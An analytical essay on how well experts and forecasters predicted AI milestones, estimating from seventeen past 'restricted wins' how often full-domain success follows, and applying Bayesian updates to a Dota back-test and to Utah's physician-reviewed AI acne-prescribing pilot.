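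It isn't clear that the experts were wrong, because they had forecast what a leading lab could do if it tried, and no leading lab seems to have tried seriously. DeepMind and OpenAI instead spent heavily on StarCraft and Dota, which had professional players and large audiences. The competition's entrants had failed to beat the best people, which suggests that the task was not trivial but is weak evidence about what a team with DeepMind's resources could have done.

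A forecast that a milestone is feasible is hard to refute, because if nobody achieves it, it may have been too hard or nobody may have tried. Levermore counted only public achievements and acknowledged that this probably understated what labs could do. He guessed that if top labs had spent the previous year on four neglected milestones, including Angry Birds and laundry, they would have had a 40 to 50 percent chance of achieving two of them.

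The StarCraft forecast has the same problem, because AlphaStar did not play from a video of the screen, as the survey required. One reader argued that the milestone was feasible even though nobody had met it, because a lab could have added image recognition and removed AlphaStar's speed limits. This may be true, but a forecaster who wants a score that others will accept needs a question about what somebody will do in public by a certain date.

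Forecasters kept pushing back the expected date for the Angry Birds milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which compares a 2019 survey with the 2016 one, shows that the median date slipped from 2020 to late 2022. Researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted 2024, and Metaculus users later predicted May 2026. In each survey, experts put the milestone only a few years away, as one would expect if they judged the task's difficulty correctly but overestimated people's interest in doing it.

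### The experts of 2022

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. By Alexander's count, the experts surveyed in 2016 had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. When he graded the 2022 forecasts a year later, those experts had already been too pessimistic about nine milestones and too optimistic about none.

That comparison is weaker evidence against the experts than it appears, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. In 2023, milestones could have arrived early, but none could yet have been late. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived before the date by which the experts gave them a 10 percent chance. If the experts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early, but eight did.

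The experts do not seem to have followed the field closely outside their own areas. Three of the nine milestones had happened before they answered. For example, they expected a program to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after the Pluribus result that Alexander's judges accepted. ChatGPT achieved five more milestones about three months after the survey, while the experts' median estimates for those five had ranged from four to ten years. Because one system achieved all five, these misses are closer to one large error than to five independent ones.

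Alexander suggests that people answer such questions partly by giving a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and the zero shift expected if they had learned nothing new and kept to their original forecasts. On this account, the 2016 experts did well partly because "five to ten years" happened to be a good answer for many milestones at the time, though it no longer was by 2022.

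### Later forecasts

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The expected dates for 21 of the 32 original milestones had moved earlier and 11 had moved later, for an average shift of one year earlier.

The researchers still thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years to solve famous open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both forecasts now look far too long, although a strict judge might object that Alpöge guided the work and that the theorem milestone, as originally worded, required AI to choose its own theorems and work autonomously.

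People with good forecasting records did no better on mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts in a relevant field or *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

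| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

For the olympiad, those probabilities correspond to Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known outcomes. Both were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

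Most individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The institute notes that this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the formula that extended the trend.

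### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasts made after 2022 at first mostly underestimated how quickly language models would improve, but forecasters seem to have adjusted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

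Some forecasts for 2025 predicted progress that was too fast. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the programming benchmark, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* acknowledged that it reached 74.5 percent. The actual rise was less than a fifth of the predicted rise.

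In 2026 forecasters may again have been too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began on April 20 and asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already within the range of the median predictions, with more than seven months left in the year. If the task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would more than quadruple by the end of December.

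Forecasts about physical tasks have mostly been too early. Experts surveyed in 2016 thought there was an even chance that robots would be able to fold laundry by about the end of 2021. That date moved to 2026 in the 2019 survey and to 2027 in the 2022 survey. Robots can now fold towels in homes they have never seen, but no published test seems to show one folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. Moving every forecast earlier after the surprises of 2022 would have made the dates for mathematics more accurate but the date for laundry less accurate.

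## How much should a forecaster change a forecast after a restricted win?

No single correction works for every task, so a forecaster has to judge each restricted win separately. One way is to start from what happened after similar wins, then adjust for how the new one differs.

### Seventeen restricted wins

The table has one row per task, and each row starts from a clear early win or public success. Mathematics has two rows because the whole olympiad is the full domain for a geometry program but a restricted version of mathematical research. "Open" means that nobody had reached the full domain by early December 2026, and the number next to it is the wait so far.

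| Restricted win | Left out | Follow-through | Lag in years | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, December 2018 | Two races, most maps, human-like limits | Top-league play with all races, 2019 | 0.9 | Same |
| Olympiad gold medal, July 2025 | Open problems | Proofs of open theorems, October 2026 | 1.2 | Same |
| Olympiad geometry, January 2024 | Three other subjects | Gold medal, July 2025 | 1.5 | Different |
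| One-hour software tasks, March 2025 | Vague goals, unwritten standards | None for whole jobs | Open, 1.7 | |
| Diplomacy without messages, 2020 | Negotiation | Full game, 2022 | 2 | Same, plus a language model |
| Blitz chess, May 1994 | Thinking time | Match win over Kasparov, May 1997 | 3.0 | Same |
| Bridge card play, March 2022 | Bidding, defense | None | Open, 4.7 | |
| Go on a 9-by-9 board, August 2009 | Most of the board | Win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 6.6 | Different |
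| Honor of Kings, one against one, August 2019 | Teammates, most heroes | None with all heroes | Open, 7.3 | |
| Robot hand turning a block, 2018 | Everyday objects | None | Open, 8 | |
| Dota 2, one against one, August 2017 | Teammates, most heroes | None with all heroes | Open, 9.3 | |
| Two-player limit poker, July 2008 | More players, free bet sizes | Six-player no-limit, June 2019 | 10.9 | Same |
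| Driving on a closed city course, November 2007 | Pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights | Public driverless taxis, October 2020 | 12.9 | Same |
| Towel folding, April 2010 | Other laundry, human speed | None | Open, 16.7 | |
| One game of checkers, 1962 | A long match, a top opponent | World title, 1994 | 32 | Different |
| Conversation about blocks, about 1970 | Every other topic | ChatGPT, 2022 | 52 | Different |
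| Translation of 60 sentences, January 1954 | Other words and subjects | Good general translation | Over 60 | Different |

AI later succeeded in the full domain after 11 of the 17 restricted wins (65 percent), but the same line of work produced that success in only six cases (35 percent). A different method succeeded in each of the three cases with the longest waits, so a forecaster who expects a task to take decades should put little weight on the method that won the restricted version.

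### Why the open cases have to stay in the count

The median lag of the 11 finished cases is 6.6 years, but that leaves out slow tasks that are still open, such as laundry. Counting the open cases as failures would also be wrong, since bridge, for example, has had less than five years.

The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses each open case for as long as it has lasted. At every lag at which some case finished, count the cases that had waited at least that long. If there were n of them and one finished, a share of 1 − 1/n went on waiting. The estimated chance of still waiting after t years is the product of these shares up to t:

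S(t) = (1 − 1/n₁) × (1 − 1/n₂) × …

| Lag in years | Cases still waiting | Share that went on waiting | Estimated chance of a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17 | 16/17 | 94% |
| 1.2 | 16 | 15/16 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 14/15 | 82% |
| 2 | 13 | 12/13 | 76% |
| 3.0 | 12 | 11/12 | 70% |
| 6.6 | 10 | 9/10 | 63% |
| 10.9 | 6 | 5/6 | 52% |
| 12.9 | 5 | 4/5 | 42% |

The count drops from 15 to 13 between the third and fourth rows because one case finished at 1.5 years and the software case leaves the count at 1.7 years. The software case is still open, so its outcome after that point is not yet known.

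By this estimate, a restricted win has about a 30 percent chance of being followed by full-domain success within five years and 37 percent within ten. The chance that the same line of work achieves that success within five years is about 24 percent. The median lag is about 13 years, twice the median for the finished cases alone.

### How far to trust 30 percent

A forecaster should not change a forecast very much after a restricted win. Even if the 17 cases were independent, the usual formula for uncertainty would give a range of about 14 to 58 percent for the five-year chance. The cases are not independent, because the same kind of general model finished both mathematics cases, OpenAI used largely the same training system for Dota and the robot hand, and Tencent could build on what OpenAI had published.

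Judges could also disagree about whether several of these projects reached the full domain. AlphaStar's later version might have lost to a professional whom the first version beat 5–0, Cicero met a lower standard than the program that played Diplomacy without messages, and driverless taxis cover a tiny part of the country. A strict judge would count all three cases as unresolved, while a generous one would accept wins with a limited pool of heroes as full-domain success in Dota and Honor of Kings.

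| Reading of the cases | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18% | 26% | 32 years |
| As in the table | 30% | 37% | 13 years |
| Generous | 42% | 49% | 11 years |

The date of the first restricted success can be just as uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes ORAC, a poker program that reportedly beat professional-level players in private tests in 1983 but mostly lost to champions the next year. If ORAC's private wins counted as the first restricted success, poker's lag would be 36 years instead of 11.

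The bias toward memorable successes probably makes the estimate too high. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, when the field seemed to be growing explosively. Hillis recalled that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." Most of those programs are missing from the table. Adding ten forgotten demonstrations that had no follow-through in their first five years would lower the five-year chance from 30 to 19 percent.

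The estimate also assumes that an open case has the same prospects as any other case that stayed open as long. That is doubtful for tasks whose developers have stopped work, such as Dota. On the other hand, the estimate may be too pessimistic about recent demonstrations. All the lags above 13 years began before 1971, when researchers had neither today's computers nor large collections of text, so they are poor evidence about how long the lag will be after a demonstration from 2026.

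### Which cases are similar enough?

A forecaster could also compare a new win with only some of these cases. The nine games in the table give a five-year chance of 33 percent. None of the five cases in language and the physical world finished within five years, and both mathematics cases did.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that an event belongs to many classes, each of which may give it a different probability. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every leading interpretation of probability has a version of the problem, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, and not just the view that they are frequencies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that it is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models,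 and two classes can give different answers without there being a single true one. Even if that is right, a forecaster still has to choose a number.

Statistics is of limited help with that choice. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A forecaster with 17 restricted wins is much closer to the single case.

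Still, comparison classes seem to work in practice. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project taught some of its volunteers a set of forecasting principles and asked them to note which ones they used. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Tetlock advises starting with the comparison class and then adjusting for the details of the case. The tournament's questions were mostly about world politics and mostly looked less than a year ahead, so this is indirect evidence about AI.

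Kokotajlo had concluded that people should use this "outside view" far more, but two years later he wrote in *Taboo “Outside View”* that the term was doing more harm than good. People were applying it to trend lines, deference to experts and distrust of strange ideas, which gave all of these the good reputation that reference classes had earned. He reserved "reference class" for a larger sample of closely similar cases and called anything looser an analogy. One reviewer replied that the distinction was useful and should be kept despite the misuse.

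By Kokotajlo's standard, doing arithmetic on the 17 cases is probably reasoning by analogy, because cases like blitz chess and a robot folding towels are not very similar. The arithmetic still helps, because it stops a forecaster from picking the one past case that fits a conclusion already reached. A forecaster should try two or three reference classes and, if the results differ, treat the spread as part of the uncertainty.

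### What goes with a short lag?

Fifteen of the cases either finished within five years or went at least five years without finishing. The five that finished within that period were StarCraft, Diplomacy, chess and both mathematics cases.

Ten of the cases had automatic scoring, meaning that a program could tell whether an attempt had succeeded. Five of those ten finished within five years, compared with none of the five cases without it. But automatic scoring does not guarantee a fast finish, since checkers took 32 years even though a computer could always tell who had won a game.

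The pattern is similar but weaker for tasks that a computer could simulate in full. Four of those nine cases reached full-domain performance within five years, compared with one of the other six. That one was Diplomacy, whose developers could not simulate human conversation and used records of human games. Nearly all the tasks with one feature also have the other, so we cannot tell from these cases which matters more.

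A restriction should also be easier to remove if it only reduces the amount of content, since the system then needs more of what it already does. AlphaStar learned two more races this way within a year. But the 1954 translation program also seemed to lack only words and rules, and its successors turned out to need knowledge about the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the similar point that an AI system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on the other 20 percent. A forecaster can rely on a restriction being easy to remove in this way only if somebody has added some content and measured how much work that took.

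The lag is shorter when failures are tolerable because a system can reach the standard sooner. For example, rough machine translation arrived decades before good translation. None of the five quick cases required near-perfect reliability. Poker is a counterexample, because it took 11 years even though a player can lose many hands and still win overall.

A short lag between a restricted win and full-domain performance probably requires money and a team that wants to continue, but both are hard to predict. OpenAI ended its work on Dota and the robot hand while important parts of both tasks remained unsolved. Funding is also not enough if the method cannot extend to the full domain. Georgetown's translation project was well funded, but it soon abandoned its original design.

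All these comparisons are suggestive at best because there are so few cases. Anyone who sorts old cases by their features also knows how they ended, which makes it easy to choose features that fit the outcomes.

### Turning a win into an update

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest when written in *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20 percent, for example, is odds of 1 to 4.

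odds after the win = odds before × P(win | full domain follows) / P(win | full domain does not follow)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Its numerator is the probability of the restricted win if a full-domain win will follow by the chosen date, and its denominator is the probability of the restricted win if a full-domain win won't follow by then.

A win that was likely whether or not the method could extend should barely change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1954 gave the Georgetown team's method a 10 percent chance of extending to open translation. Because the team had fitted its program to the demonstration sentences, success might have had a probability of 95 percent if the method could extend and 90 percent if it couldn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.06, so the success raises the forecast from 10 to 10.5 percent. If outsiders had chosen the sentences, the two probabilities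 might have been 60 and 10 percent, and a success would have raised the forecast to 40 percent. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values.

According to a history of AI that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that the principles behind great chess would apply to all intelligent behavior. But a program can win at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions, which helps little with most other things people do. A chess victory was therefore almost as likely if general intelligence was still far away as if it was close.

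The likelihood ratio is large when developers remove part of a restriction on a system and its performance hardly drops, as happened with OpenAI's Dota system in the summer of 2018. If a method that will reach the full game passes such a test 80 percent of the time, and one that will stall passes 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 4, and a pass raises a forecast of 50 percent to 80 percent.

Failure at such a test should lower the forecast only if the test was fair. AlphaStar's live test in January 2019 was unfair because that agent had been trained less than the earlier ones.

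There are two easy ways to count the same evidence twice. The first is to start from the table's 30 percent and then adjust for the fact that a restricted win took place. Every case in the table began with such a win, so the ratio should cover only what distinguishes this win from the others. The second is to multiply ratios for results that share an explanation. AlphaStar won ten games in December 2018, and a ratio of 2 for each would multiply the odds by 1,024. But fast clicking could account for all ten wins, so the later games added little evidence.

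### A back-test from August 2017

In the week after OpenAI won at one-on-one Dota, a forecaster could have asked whether an AI would beat the reigning world champions in a five-on-five match by the end of August 2019. The question has two versions, one with a limited pool of heroes and one with every hero and item.

Eight of the 17 cases had begun by then: checkers, chess, Go, translation, conversation, poker, driving and towels. None had reached its full domain within two years. Because eight failures don't prove that success was impossible, a common correction adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives a starting probability of (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10 percent, for the full game.

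The limited version is better compared with partial steps. Chess programs went from blitz to rapid games in three months, and Go programs went from a nine-stone head start to a six-stone one in just under two years. Driverless cars took slightly more than two years to go from an open desert course to a city course, and poker programs took more than eight to go from fixed bets to bets of any size. Two of the four steps, or 50 percent, took less than two years. But adding four teammates to Dota was a bigger change than removing three stones in Go, so 25 percent seems a fair starting point, between 10 and 50 percent.

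The next step is to adjust for the features of the case. A computer can run Dota and identify the winner. Among the eight earlier cases, both that had finished within seven years shared this feature, compared with two of the other six. With the same correction, the ratio is

(3/4) / (3/8) = 2

OpenAI also had money and had named a team of five as its next goal. If companies that go on to succeed announce such goals twice as often as those that don't, that is another factor of 2. This factor applies only to the limited version, because OpenAI had not promised to play every hero.

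| Version | Starting probability | Starting odds | Ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited hero pool | 25% | 1 to 3 | 2 × 2 | 57% |
| Every hero and item | 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 | 18% |

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019 in a version of the game limited to 17 heroes, but no AI system went on to beat them at the full game. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.03.

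This is a weak test, because it is hard to choose such numbers fairly once the result is known. The starting estimate of 25 percent has the least support. A forecaster who started the limited version at 10 percent would have ended at 31 percent and scored 0.48, while one who started at 50 percent would have ended at 80 percent and scored 0.04. The choice of comparison cases mattered more than the rest of the calculation. A more robust benefit of the method is that the forecaster must give separate answers for a limited win and a full one, which are different events.

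### An AI that may prescribe for acne

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Adults in Utah fill out a questionnaire, scan their face with a phone, and receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

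ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches them. The AI then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterward. In the last stage, a physician checks a 10 percent sample each month, plus every side effect or case the AI escalates. To advance, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two stages together last at least 12 weeks, so the third can't begin before late December. The company does not seem to have published any results yet.

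This case differs from most in the table because many of its restrictions limit what the AI is permitted to do and do not show the limits of its ability. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, covers only the activities in the company's proposal, and states that it is not an endorsement. Officials could remove such limits with a signature, or end the program even if the AI did well.

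Utah has quickly expanded what it permits medical AI to do. In January, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state program in the country to let an AI take part in prescribing decisions, and it covered only renewals. State and federal law did not allow even that, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signaled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). By October, Utah had added three more pilots, for acne, refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). The nine months from renewals to initial prescriptions mostly measure how fast Utah granted permission, so they are weak evidence of how fast the technology improved.

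The limits of an AI's ability are harder to see. An AI that treats acne does not have to examine a patient's abdomen, weigh several diseases against each other or notice that an old drug has stopped working. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued in April that even a refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and it urged the state to suspend the renewal program, which it had learned about only after the launch. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but a high average can hide errors in the few cases where the right decision is to stop a drug.

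The pilot could provide good evidence about acne. If the target means 95 agreements in the first 100 patients, a program that agrees with physicians 97 percent of the time would reach it about 92 percent of the time. A program that agrees 90 percent of the time would reach it about 6 percent of the time, so the first program is about 16 times as likely to succeed. But physicians who see the program's choice before they decide may agree with it more readily than if they had chosen on their own.

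A record of treating 500 acne patients without serious harm would provide much weaker evidence about medicine in general. Nolla chose acne because it is "well understood, low risk," so a mediocre program might also achieve that record. By the 3/n rule, the record would show only that the rate of serious harm is probably below 0.6 percent.

Suppose the full domain is first prescriptions for most common conditions, with no clinician checking each one beforehand, about as safely as primary-care doctors and as a permanent service in at least one US state. The deadline is the end of 2031. The forecast is then a product:

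P(able by then) × P(permitted by then | able)

For ability, the table starts at 30 percent. A program cannot score most prescriptions, because their effects take weeks and depend on the patient. None of the five quick cases lacked automatic scoring, while five of the ten slow ones did. With the same correction as before, the ratio is (1/7)/(1/2), or 0.29, which lowers the estimate to 11 percent.

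That seems much too low. The five slow cases without automatic scoring were robots, a car and two language programs from before 1971, whereas prescribing mostly involves reading, asking questions and reasoning, which general models now do well. Nolla's AI may also be able to handle more than acne. A starting estimate of 60 percent for ability seems more reasonable, though other forecasters could defend quite different numbers.

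A forecast of 40 percent might be a fair starting point for permission. A Utah draft law of November 24 would still confine AI that acts before a clinician's review to temporary agreements like Nolla's, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft would not count checking a sample, or checking after the prescription has reached the patient, as meaningful review, so the rule would cover Nolla's second and third stages. It would also make whoever controls such a system liable for malpractice. By contrast, a draft US Senate bill would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs clinical tasks on its own.

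The starting forecast is therefore 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent. The table shows how the forecast might change with the pilot's result. For ability, the assumed chance that the pilot would reach its third stage is 90 percent if AI will be able to do the full task by 2031, and 75 percent if it won't. For permission, the assumed chance is 80 percent if a state will later grant permission, and 40 percent if none will.

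| Result | Ability | Permission | Full domain by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Pilot reaches the third stage | 64% | 57% | 37% |
| State stops the pilot early | 38% | 18% | 7% |

Success would raise the forecast mainly by making permission for wider use more likely. An early stop would change the forecast more, because a program that fails at acne is unlikely to be ready for harder conditions and a scandal could make other states cautious. But if the program stopped only because Nolla attracted too few patients, the forecast should hardly change.

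The two parts also depend on each other. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, says that the biggest obstacle, ahead of policy, is the lack of proof that the tools work. If he is right, good evidence of ability would make permission more likely. The most useful evidence would come from removing part of the restriction. Nolla could, for example, test its AI on patients who have several conditions and take several drugs, and compare its choices with those of physicians who had not seen the AI's.
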